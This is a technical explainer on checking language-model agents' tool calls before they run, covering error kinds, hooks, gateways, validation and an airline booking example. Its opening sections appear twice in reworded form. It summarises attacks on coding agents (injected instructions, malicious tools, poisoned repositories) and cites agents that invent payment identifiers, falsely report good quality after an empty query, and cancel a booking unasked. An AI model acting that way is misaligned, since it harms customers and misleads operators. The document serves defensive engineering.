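# Checking a language-model agent's tool calls before they run

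## How an agent calls a tool, and how a call can be wrong

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a language model choose actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or booking a flight. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software then carries out the request. *Middleware* (software that sits between the model and its tools) can inspect the call before it runs and block it. This inspection is a *pre-call check*. When the check blocks a call, the middleware usually returns a *rejection message* that explains the fault, so that the model can write a better call.

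### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between an application and a model. The developer declares which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to call them. A turn begins when the application sends the model the conversation and a *tool specification* for each tool: its name, a description and a machine-readable list of allowed arguments, usually written in JSON Schema. The model replies with a tool call and stops. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model never receives the code behind a tool, only the specification and the results.

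Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's servers, and the operation has normally finished by the time the application receives the response. An application can therefore check only the calls that it runs itself.

Take an invented airline whose customer-service agent has a tool for booking the cheapest available seat in a given cabin:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Book the cheapest seat in a cabin and charge it.",
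  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin":      {"type": "string"},
      "destination": {"type": "string"},
      "date":        {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "cabin":       {"enum": ["basic_economy", "economy", "business"]},
      "payment_id":  {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date", "cabin", "payment_id"]
  }
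}
```

On Tuesday, December 8, 2026, a customer in Chicago asks for the cheapest flight to Boston on Friday, paid with a gift card. The agent first looks up the customer's profile, which lists a credit card, `credit_card_2210`, and a gift card, `gift_card_4417`. A matching call would be:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "input": {
    "origin": "ORD",
    "destination": "BOS",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
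    "cabin": "basic_economy",
    "payment_id": "gift_card_4417"
  }
}
```

The agent had to translate almost every value here. It turned "Friday" into a date, "cheapest" into a cabin, and "a gift card" into an identifier from an earlier lookup. It based these translations on the *agent context*, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, and the earlier calls with their results.

### Five wrong calls

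| What the model writes | Kind of error | What a check needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No `date` at all | Interface error | The tool specification |
| `cabin` set to `cheapest`, which is not on the allowed list | Interface error | The tool specification |
| `date` set to `2025-12-12`, a Friday almost a year in the past | Failed runtime condition | Today's date, or more generally the state of the system behind the tool |
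| `payment_id` set to `gift_card_1001`, which appears nowhere in the conversation | Semantic error | The agent context |
| The matching call above, at an airline that takes no gift cards for flights leaving within seven days | Forbidden action | The airline's rules and the facts they refer to |

The first three kinds follow *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), which separates calls that break the tool's input contract, valid calls that cannot run, and valid calls that do not serve the task. The call in the last row needs a separate kind because it is well formed and would run and do exactly what the customer asked.

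Interface errors are easy to detect. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the main varieties: a tool that does not exist, an undeclared or missing argument, and a value of the wrong type or outside its permitted range. Fixed code can detect all of these from the list of tools, without the conversation. They are also the errors that strong models make least often. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) counted failed calls in puzzle-like tasks at four levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged at most 0.3 calls per task with a missing required argument at any level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 0.5. The older GPT-5 averaged 8.7 at one level, and MiniMax-M2 averaged 13.4 at the hardest. The usefulness of checking for interface errors therefore depends heavily on the model.

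The past date passes the specification, which requires only a date format, so a checker needs the current date to catch the error. The date is also a semantic error, since the customer meant this Friday. The kinds of error overlap, and a builder will normally want to use the most easily obtained information that reveals the problem. Other runtime conditions are harder to test in advance. Seat availability depends on the booking system, and another customer may take the last seat between the check and the call. A well-built tool rejects such calls anyway, so the agent usually just wastes a step.

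There is no similar safeguard against the invented `payment_id`, because the specification accepts any string. The payment system will presumably refuse an ID that matches no card, but if the ID matches somebody else's card, the booking may go through and charge that person.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports a similar case from a manufacturing analytics system, where an agent built on Qwen3-32B queried a database for failures at `BOND-1`, a station that did not exist in the plant model. The query returned zero rows and no error, and the agent reported excellent quality at the bonding station. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, where the specification allowed any string as an identifier, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values. The rate will differ for other models and tools, but the case shows that a wrong argument can satisfy the specification and run without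 an error from the tool.

Semantic errors include more than invented values. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) has one error category for choosing the wrong tool and another for giving the right tool wrong values, such as swapped identities or wrong dates. If the agent charged `credit_card_2210`, the identifier would be genuine and present in the context, but the call would still be wrong because the customer asked for the gift card. A check therefore has to compare the call with the request, not just look for each value in the conversation. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines an "action mismatch" as an action that contradicts the agent's preceding reasoning. Comparing the call with that reasoning is a weaker check than comparing it with the request, because the reasoning may itself be mistaken.

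Sigdel and Baral offer limited evidence that a better specification may increase semantic errors, though I would not rely on the numbers. When they replaced prose documentation with JSON Schema, the mean number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, while calls that were valid but unhelpful rose from 0.93 to 3.03. No run completed its task under either condition.

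## How an agent calls a tool, and how a call can be wrong

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a language model choose actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or booking a flight. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software then carries out the request. *Middleware*, software that sits between the model and its tools, can inspect the call before it runs and block it. This inspection is called a *pre-call check*. When the check blocks a call, the middleware usually returns a *rejection message* that explains the fault so that the model can write a better call.

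### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between an application and a model. The application's developer declares which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to call them. A turn begins when the application sends the model the conversation so far and a *tool specification* for each tool, which contains its name, a description and a machine-readable list of allowed arguments, usually in JSON Schema notation. The model replies with a tool call and stops. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model receives only the specifications and the results, never the tools' code.

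Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's servers, and a call to one has normally finished by the time the application receives the response. An application can therefore check a call in advance only if it runs the call itself.

Take an invented airline whose customer-service agent has a tool for booking the cheapest available seat in a given cabin:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
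  "description": "Book the cheapest seat in a cabin and charge it.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin":      {"type": "string"},
      "destination": {"type": "string"},
      "date":        {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "cabin":       {"enum": ["basic_economy", "economy", "business"]},
      "payment_id":  {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date", "cabin", "payment_id"]
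  }
}
```

On Tuesday, December 8, 2026, a customer in Chicago asks for the cheapest flight to Boston on Friday, paid with a gift card. The agent first looks up the customer's profile, which lists a credit card, `credit_card_2210`, and a gift card, `gift_card_4417`. A matching call would be:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "input": {
    "origin": "ORD",
    "destination": "BOS",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
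    "cabin": "basic_economy",
    "payment_id": "gift_card_4417"
  }
}
```

The agent translated almost every value here from the user's words. "Friday" became a date, "cheapest" became a cabin, and "a gift card" became an identifier from an earlier lookup. It based those translations on the *agent context*: the instructions, the user's messages, and the earlier calls with their results.

### Five wrong calls

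| What the model writes | Kind of error | What a check needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No `date` at all | Interface error | The tool specification |
| `cabin` set to `cheapest`, which is not on the allowed list | Interface error | The tool specification |
| `date` set to `2025-12-12`, a Friday almost a year in the past | Failed runtime condition | Today's date, or more generally the state of the system behind the tool |
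| `payment_id` set to `gift_card_1001`, which appears nowhere in the conversation | Semantic error | The agent context |
| The matching call above, at an airline that takes no gift cards for flights leaving within seven days | Forbidden action | The airline's rules and the facts they refer to |

The first three kinds follow *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), which separates calls that break the tool's input contract, valid calls that cannot run, and valid calls that do not serve the task. The call in the last row needs a separate kind because it is well formed, would run, and does exactly what the customer asked.

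Interface errors are easy to detect because fixed code can find them using only the list of tools, with no knowledge of the conversation. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the main types as a tool that does not exist, an undeclared or missing argument, and a value of the wrong type or outside its permitted range. Some strong models now rarely make these errors, so the value of checking for them depends heavily on the model. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) counted failed calls at four levels of task difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged at most 0.3 calls per task with a missing required argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 0.5. The older GPT-5 averaged 8.7 at one level, and MiniMax-M2 averaged 13.4 at the hardest.

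The past date passes the specification, which requires only a value in date format. Detecting the error requires knowing the current date. The date is also a semantic error, since the customer meant this Friday. The kinds of error overlap, and a builder will normally want to use the most easily obtained information that reveals the problem. Other runtime conditions are harder to test in advance. Checking whether a seat is still free requires information from the booking system, and another customer may take the last seat between the check and the call. A well-built tool rejects such calls anyway, so the agent usually just wastes a step.

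The invented `payment_id` is more dangerous. The specification accepts any string. The payment system will presumably refuse an ID that matches no card, but if the ID matches somebody else's card, that person may be charged for the booking.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports a similar case from a manufacturing analytics system, where an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B queried a database for failures at a station with the identifier `BOND-1`. The plant had no such station. The query returned zero rows and no error, and the agent reported excellent quality at the bonding station. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls and no restriction on the identifiers, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values. The rate will differ for other models and tools, but the case shows how a wrong argument can meet the tool's specification and run without an error.

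Semantic errors include more than invented values. The error scheme in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) has one category for choosing the wrong tool and another for wrong values in the right tool, such as swapped identities or wrong dates. If the agent charged `credit_card_2210`, the call would be wrong because the customer asked for the gift card, even though the identifier is real and appears in the context. A check that only looks for each value somewhere in the conversation would miss this. Comparing the call with the agent's own plan can also miss errors. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines an "action mismatch" as an action that contradicts the agent's preceding reasoning, but a call can agree with reasoning that was itself mistaken.

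A stricter specification may do little to prevent calls that are valid but unhelpful. When Sigdel and Baral replaced prose documentation with JSON Schema, the mean number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the mean number of valid but unhelpful calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03. No run completed its task under either condition. These results are weak evidence because the test used only eight tasks and a model with half a billion parameters. Part of the rise may also have come from the drop in invalid calls, since only valid calls can count as unhelpful.

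A check can catch the forbidden booking only if it has the airline's rule, the departure date and the fact that `gift_card_4417` is a gift card. An agent's permission to use a tool can also change from one step to the next. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* has a separate class for a correct call to a real, high-risk tool that the agent isn't allowed to use at the current step.

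In all five examples the model wrote a call, but agents also often fail by leaving out a required call, which gives a pre-call check nothing to inspect. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written procedures, found that 58% of failed checks concerned a required call that the agent never made.

### Other ways to deal with a bad call

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of open-source middleware components from IBM. In the paper, "pre-tool" means the stage after the model generates a call and before the call runs. The component for this stage, SPARC, takes the proposed call, the tool specifications and the agent context as input. The paper contrasts SPARC with training methods, which improve the average quality of a model's calls but do not decide whether a particular call should run.

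Another option is to constrain the model's output during generation so that it always fits the schema. This would rule out the bad cabin value but not a wrong payment identifier, because the schema accepts any string in that field.

Software can also check for errors after a tool call runs. ALTK has a component that detects tool responses that look like successes but are not, such as a reply with a success code and the text "Service under maintenance". Checking after execution is often good enough for a search, since the agent can search again, but it catches a problem with a booking only after the charge has gone through.

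A system can also ask a person before a call runs. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need with a customer who wants to change a basic-economy ticket. The policy forbids changes, so the agent cancels the reservation, which the customer never wanted. SABER's system asks the user to confirm every call that would change something and lets the rest through, which limits interruptions to about one turn in six. A person can supply a preference that appears nowhere in the context, but answering takes their attention. A builder can use all of these methods together, and *SPARC* presents its toolkit as a complement to existing agent frameworks.

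### Why it matters to check before the call

State-changing calls made up 14–18% of steps in the runs Cuadron and colleagues studied. The researchers compared runs by three models with successful reference runs and counted the extra and missing calls in each. Each extra or missing state-changing call was associated with 87–96% lower odds of success on airline tasks and 55–92% lower odds on retail tasks. For read-only calls, the reduction was between 1% and 19%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because the benchmark grades tasks largely by the final state of a database, which an extra lookup does not change. A real airline's customer would also care largely about that final state.

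If a state-changing call could always be undone, one could let it run and repair the damage later. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The party responsible can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Permission to call a tool doesn't guarantee any of these. The flight booking fails at least the third, because the payment reaches outside parties, and a later refund compensates for it without restoring the original state. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, so the true count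 is quite uncertain.

Even when a call can be undone, the undo may need preparation before the call runs. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of deleting a database, which destroys the information needed to reverse the deletion. It therefore divides each tool into three parts, one that saves what the reversal will need, one that acts, and one that reverses the action. It treats external mail and payments as irreversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

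Restarting the agent from a saved point does not solve the problem either, because it restores the agent's own records but leaves the charge on the card. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the restored agent may then pay again. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so the receiver can discard duplicates. But an agent's model writes the request again, possibly in a different form, so the old key may not match. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs and estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35.

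### Two ways for a check to fail

A check can block a correct call, which is a *false rejection*, or let a wrong one through, which is a *missed error*. For example, it would be a false rejection to block the correct gift-card booking because the check cannot find the lookup result, and a missed error to accept `gift_card_1001`. A false rejection wastes time and may lead the model to replace a good call with a bad one. The harm from a missed error depends on what the call does.

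The two rates have different denominators. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 50 are wrong. A check that catches 80% of the wrong calls and blocks 4% of the correct ones will stop 40 wrong calls and 38 correct ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistaken. If a better model makes fewer wrong calls and the two rates stay the same, the mistaken share of rejections grows.

Tightening a check normally catches more harmful calls but also interrupts more harmless ones, and the ratio between the two varies a lot. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs against several rules for when to pause and ask a person. A rule that paused only for high-severity actions would have caught 9 of 29 attacks and interrupted 1,209 harmless runs a total of 1,087 times. A rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have caught 18 attacks, with 1,895 interruptions. A third rule, which also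 considered what data the agent had already read, would have caught all 29 with only nine more interruptions, but the 11 extra catches all depended on treating a web-page visit as a possible leak.

### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on tool calls comes from two test suites. τ-bench gives an agent tools, a written policy and a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. It then checks the resulting database and what the agent told the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to guide the customer as well as act.

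Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 version of the benchmark, includes corrections, so scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model writes the right call for a request and whether it refrains when no call is appropriate. The benchmark judges a call by its parsed structure. It also has tasks that run over several steps. In version 4, agentic tasks make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks 30%, according to the documentation of the testing tool EvalScope.

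## Where to put the check

A developer can put a pre-call check in four places between the model's reply and the operation. A *hook* is a function that the agent framework runs just before it executes a tool call. A *wrapper* is code around a single tool, so every call to the tool goes through it first. A *gateway* is a separate server that relays calls from agents to tools. The *tool server* is the program that carries out the operation, such as an airline's booking system. A check close to the model can use more of the conversation, while one close to the tool has fresher data and is harder to bypass.

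| Position | Information available | Who usually controls it | How a call can miss it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | The call and often the conversation; the user's identity if the application supplies it | The agent's developer | The developer registered the hook for other tools or another agent |
| Wrapper | The arguments and the tool's name, plus whatever the developer passes in | The developer of the tool or the agent | Somebody adds a tool without the wrapper |
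| Gateway | The call, the user and the target server, but usually not the conversation | A platform or security team | The agent connects to a tool directly |
| Tool server | The arguments, the authenticated caller and live data, but usually not the conversation | The tool's owner | Another program writes to the same database |

Hooks differ in how much of the conversation they receive. LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes a hook called `wrap_tool_call`, which is attached to the agent and runs around every tool call it makes. It receives the call and the agent's state, including the messages so far. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, has a `PreToolUse` hook that receives the tool's name, the arguments and a session identifier, so a check that needs the conversation has to look it up. The equivalent hook in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), `before_tool_callback`,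 receives the tool, its arguments and a context object, according to Google's *Types of Callbacks*.

A wrapper often has less information. NVIDIA's *nat.middleware.defense.defense_middleware_pre_tool_verifier* documents one that uses a language model to check whether a function's input contains malicious instructions. The model receives the input and the function's name, so it might detect an instruction hidden in an argument, but it could not detect that the airline's customer had asked to pay with a gift card.

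The same limit applies at many gateways. ContextForge is an open-source gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. IBM's *Plugin Framework Specification* lists the tool's name and arguments, the user, the user's organization and the server as inputs to a ContextForge check, but not the conversation. Wright and colleagues offer SPARC, their pre-call component, both as a library for agent code and through ContextForge. The gateway version lets administrators protect a third-party agent without changing its code, but they need some way to give SPARC the conversation.

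### What a check can return

Most hooks follow roughly the same contract. They receive a call and then allow it, deny it with a reason, replace its arguments, or pause until a person approves it:

```
before_tool_call(call, context):
    call = tidy_arguments(call)              # replace, e.g. fix a date format
    problem = find_problem(call, context)
    if problem:
        return deny(problem)                 # the tool does not run
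    if needs_approval(call, context):
        return pause(call)                   # a person decides
    return allow(call)                       # run with the current arguments
```

| Decision | Claude Agent SDK | LangChain | Google ADK | ContextForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Return `allow` | Run the tool's handler | Return `None` | Return "continue" |
| Deny | Return `deny` and a reason | Return a message without running the handler | Return a dictionary, which stands in for the tool's result | Return a violation |
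| Replace | Return `updatedInput` | Run the handler with changed arguments | Change the arguments and return `None` | Return a changed payload |
| Pause | Return `ask` or `defer` | Add the human-in-the-loop middleware | No return value for this | No return value for this |

Small differences between these contracts can cause serious bugs. In the Claude Agent SDK, a hook that returns an empty dictionary neither allows nor blocks the call. In ADK's Python version, an empty dictionary stops the tool from running and becomes its result. Returning `None` lets the tool run in ADK but counts as a hook failure in the Claude Agent SDK. A check copied from the Claude Agent SDK to ADK could block every correct call, and one copied the other way could fail whenever it finds nothing wrong.

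In the Claude Agent SDK, returning `allow` approves the call, rather than just reporting that the check found no problem, so the user may never see a confirmation prompt that would otherwise have appeared. A check that only tests whether a payment identifier is genuine should return an empty dictionary and leave permission to the normal rules. If several hooks disagree, the order of priority is `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, then `allow`.

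It also matters whether the model or the user receives the reason for a denial. Anthropic's hook sends the reason to the model, which can then correct the call. According to GitHub's documentation for its Copilot SDK, a denial blocks the tool and shows the reason to the user.

Replacing arguments is convenient for harmless format changes, but it can mislead the model about what happened. Google's sample callback changes "Canada" to "France", so a call for Canada's capital returns "Paris". LangChain's human-in-the-loop middleware, which lets a reviewer edit a call, reduces this problem by noting in the result that a human replaced the call. Its documentation still advises small edits, because a large one may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again, which could mean a second charge if the tool is `book_flight`.

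Replacement also has to come before checking. In LangChain, the first middleware in the list wraps all the others, so a later one can change arguments the first has already approved. The Claude Agent SDK runs matching hooks in parallel, so a check cannot rely on another hook having finished its changes. The simplest solution is to put both steps in one function, as in the pseudocode.

### Calls that miss the check

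A check registered for specific tools can miss the same action done through another tool. Anthropic's example hook is meant to stop an agent from changing `.env` files, which often hold passwords, but the developer registers it only for the `Write` and `Edit` tools. If the agent changes the file with a shell command, the hook does not run. The hook also looks for a forward slash before the filename, so it misses Windows paths.

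LangChain's human-in-the-loop middleware pauses only for tools the developer has listed, so a new booking tool would run without review until somebody added it to the list. An ADK callback belongs to one agent, so a second agent with the same tool needs its own callback. codehalwell's *Callbacks and Plugins*, an independent guide to ADK, explains that a plugin covers every agent in a *runner*, the component that executes them, though it doesn't recommend a particular choice.

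A gateway has similar gaps. The ContextForge gateway lets administrators restrict a check to certain tools, users or organizations. Before version 1.0.0-RC3, a check ran if any of its conditions matched. Now all the conditions in a group must match. If a check is configured for one organization and one tool, upgrading may therefore reduce its coverage from all of that organization's calls to only its calls to that tool, even if the configuration file stays the same. Administrators can also restrict a check by content type, but the client sets that label and can get it wrong.

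A check can also run but have no effect. By default, if a `PreToolUse` hook crashes, the Claude Agent SDK sends the application a warning and passes the call to the normal permission rules, which may allow it. Setting `onFailure` to `"block"` stops the call instead. A timeout blocks the call whatever the setting. ContextForge's default mode, `enforce`, blocks a call when a check fails, but `enforce_ignore_error` lets it through, and `permissive` only logs violations. NVIDIA's verifier has a similar logging mode, less obviously named `partial_compliance`.

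Some checks cover only part of the data. NVIDIA's verifier inspects a tool's input before the call but does not evaluate a response that the tool streams piece by piece. A malicious instruction in a streamed web page would reach the agent unless another component caught it. The verifier also splits long inputs into overlapping windows and limits how many it examines. If an input has more windows than the limit, the verifier picks windows at even intervals, which can leave unexamined gaps.

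These failures are hard to notice because the tool usually works normally and the check's log shows no rejection, just as it would for a correct call. A developer can find many of the gaps by comparing the calls that ran with the calls that the check assessed. The Claude Agent SDK makes this fairly easy, since the hooks that run before and after a call receive the same call identifier, and a hook registered without a tool filter runs for every tool. The comparison would reveal the shell command that the `.env` hook missed, but not a check that assessed the right call with too little information.

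### Effects that do not appear in the call

Even a check that covers every tool call may be unable to determine what a call will do. If a coding agent tries to run `python run_tests.py`, the call contains the script's name but not what the script does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tool called `validate_patch` that checks a patch file as advertised, then silently deletes a system file that stores group passwords. Both the call and the tool's output look normal.

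AgentBouncer places the check at a lower level, on *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It intercepts these requests while the tool runs, before the operating system carries them out. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle most of them. For the rest, a language model judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it, based on the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation and the requested operation. A denied operation fails with a permission error, but the tool can continue, and the agent gets a note about the denial.

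Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of attacking a coding agent to make 340 attacks. In each attack, they added a malicious instruction to the task, supplied a malicious tool, planted a harmful script on the machine along with an instruction to run it, or hid harmful code in the repository so that ordinary testing would run it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Its last column gives the share of 85 ordinary tasks that the agent solved when it was not under attack.

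| Defense | Malicious instruction | Malicious tool | Planted script | Poisoned repository | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 6% | 89% | 0% | 20% | 64% |
| Drift: compares calls with a plan | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Llama Guard: classifies each call | 0% | 13% | 15% | 18% | 1% |
| AgentSentinel: reacts to events during execution | 16% | 51% | 26% | 42% | 76% |
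| AgentBouncer: checks system calls | 13% | 7% | 15% | 7% | 73% |

Drift stopped most of the malicious instructions but none of the other attacks, because the calls in those attacks matched its plan. The two other call-level defenses did better only by being more restrictive. AgentSpec stopped the planted scripts with a rule that refused every use of Python, and Llama Guard blocked about 72% of harmless calls in attack-free runs. AgentSentinel monitored execution but responded after the event, and in 24 cases the attack had taken full effect by the time it killed the process. With only 85 tasks, small differences in the last column mean little.

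AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and added $0.0036 in model costs. The fixed rules and stored decisions keep the cost down. An average run involved 28,167 decisions, and the language model made about eight of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that using the model for every decision would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved operations that looked harmless on their own, such as reading a configuration file. The language model also isn't shown what a program writes to a file, and 5 of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell's startup file succeeded. AgentBouncer wouldn't help much with semantic errors either. It withholds tool results from its language model, so the model would have no customer profile to show that `gift_card_1001` was invented. System-call checks are most useful for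 agents that run scripts or untrusted tools, and they need a semantic check alongside them.

### Changes between the check and the call

A check can be correct when it runs but out of date by the time the tool runs, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The invented `book_flight` tool is especially exposed to this because the call contains no price. Suppose a hook looks up the cheapest fare, finds $140 and allows the call. If the last seat at that price sells before the tool runs, the tool will book the next cheapest seat, perhaps at $310, with the same arguments that the hook approved.

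Waiting for a person makes the gap between the check and the call longer. LangChain lets a developer write a test that decides whether a call needs approval, and the middleware runs this test again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. For example, a test might require approval for fares above $300. If the fare is $310, the reviewer rejects the booking, and the fare then falls to $290, the agent books the flight anyway. LangChain's documentation therefore requires the test to give the same result both times, so the test can't look up the current price.

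Stored approvals have the same weakness. AgentBouncer reuses its decisions within a run, so if an attacker changes a script after approval, the new version can start without another review. This risk is limited because deleting a file or contacting a new server would normally still require a separate decision.

Only the tool server can reliably close the gap, by testing the condition and carrying out the operation as one indivisible step. A hook runs outside the server, so it cannot do this no matter how recent its data is. For the airline, this means adding a `max_price` argument to `book_flight` and having the server compare it with the current fare in the same database transaction that reserves the seat. The server should then charge no more than the fare at which it reserved the seat.

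The server should repeat other checks as well, because it may receive calls from the airline's website, a second agent or an employee's script, none of which go through the first agent's hook. The server can also use the login session to identify the caller, whereas an identifier in the arguments is only text that the model wrote.

### Where to check a flight booking

For `book_flight`, the airline should use a hook in the agent and validation in the booking server. The hook is the natural place to compare the payment method and date with the customer's request, because the agent's application has both the messages and the profile lookup. The developer should register the hook for every tool, so that a new tool is checked as soon as it is added, and should let harmless searches through quickly. If the hook crashes, a search can continue but a booking should stop.

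The server should confirm that the payment card belongs to the logged-in customer, that the date is not in the past, and that a seat is available within the price limit. It should also enforce the seven-day rule on gift cards, which applies to every booking however it arrives. The hook can test this rule earlier to give the model a clearer explanation, but then the airline has to keep two copies of the rule up to date.

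A gateway would add little while the airline has one agent and one booking server. It becomes more useful once several teams or outside companies connect their own agents, because the airline can then apply the same access rules and logging to all of them. The booking server should then accept agent calls only from the gateway, because otherwise an agent with the server's address could bypass the gateway. The booking agent runs no scripts, so system-call checks would mostly add delay.

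## Checking the call against the tool's specification

A *schema check* is fixed code that compares a tool call with the tool's specification. It is the cheapest pre-call check and the natural one to run first. It works in this order:

1. Parse the model's output as JSON, and stop if it does not parse.
2. Look up the tool by its exact name, and stop if there is no such tool.
3. Reject any argument that the specification does not declare.
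4. Test whether every required argument is present.
5. Compare the type of each value with the declared type.
6. Test each value against its list of allowed values or its permitted range.
7. Test formats, such as dates and email addresses.
8. Apply conditional rules, which make one argument depend on another.

Once it has found the tool, the check should collect every error before rejecting the call, so that the model can fix them all at once. It should apply conditional rules last, because a missing value can trigger a rule unrelated to the real mistake.

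Most developers leave steps 3 to 8 to a validation library, but the defaults can be surprisingly lenient. JSON Schema accepts undeclared arguments unless the author sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. Version 2020-12 also treats `format` as a comment unless the developer turns format checking on. The airline's `book_flight` specification does nothing about either default, so some bad calls get through:

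| Call to `book_flight` | Default settings | Strict settings | Should it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching call | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| No `date` | Rejected | Rejected | No |
| `cabin` set to `cheapest` | Rejected | Rejected | No |
| `date` set to `Friday` | Passes | Rejected | No |
| An undeclared `max_price` of 150 | Passes | Rejected | No |
| `date` set to `2025-12-12` | Passes | Passes | No |
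| `payment_id` set to the invented `gift_card_1001` | Passes | Passes | No |
| `payment_id` set to the customer's credit card | Passes | Passes | No |
| The matching call, at an airline that takes no gift cards within seven days of departure | Passes | Passes | No |

The undeclared `max_price` shows why step 3 matters. If the booking server ignores arguments it does not recognize, a customer who set a limit of $150 may pay $310, and the model gets no sign that the limit failed.

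The last four calls pass even under strict settings. JSON Schema has no keyword for today's date, so catching the past date takes a line of ordinary code. A pattern could require `payment_id` to start with `gift_card_` or `credit_card_`, but the invented identifier also matches that pattern.

*Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard that covers tool calls, requires servers to validate all tool inputs. The server reports a bad argument in a tool result marked as an error, which the client should show to the model. It reports an unknown tool name as a protocol error, which the client doesn't have to show to the model. A developer who wants the model to correct a misspelled tool name should therefore make sure the client passes both kinds of error to the model.

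### Rules that connect arguments

*Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect for MCP* (Hungerford, 2025) made JSON Schema 2020-12 the default for MCP tools that don't declare another version. MCP still allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level of an input schema, so a tool's author could restrict each argument separately but had to explain any rule connecting two arguments in prose. The MCP release of July 28, 2026 removed this limit, as *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) had proposed.

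| Keyword | What an author can state | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| `oneOf` | The call must match exactly one of several forms | Find a booking by its code or by the passenger's name, but not both |
| `if`, `then`, `else` | A rule applies only under a condition | Gift cards do not pay for business class |
| `dependentRequired` | One argument makes another compulsory | A companion's name requires a date of birth |
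| `$defs`, `$ref` | Several arguments share one definition | `origin` and `destination` use the same airport-code rule |
| `unevaluatedProperties` | Reject arguments that no part of a combined schema covers | Reject `max_price` in every form of the call |

The gift-card rule would look like this inside the schema:

```json
"if": {
  "properties": {"payment_id": {"pattern": "^gift_card_"}},
  "required": ["payment_id"]
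},
"then": {
  "properties": {"cabin": {"enum": ["basic_economy", "economy"]}}
}
```

The `required` line inside the condition is easy to forget. Without it, a call with no `payment_id` satisfies the condition, because the pattern applies only when the field is present. A business-class booking with a missing payment method would then produce a second, misleading error about the cabin.

Even the full vocabulary of standard JSON Schema cannot express the airline's seven-day rule, because the rule depends on the current date. It also cannot require a return date to be later than the departure date, because it does not compare the values of two arguments.

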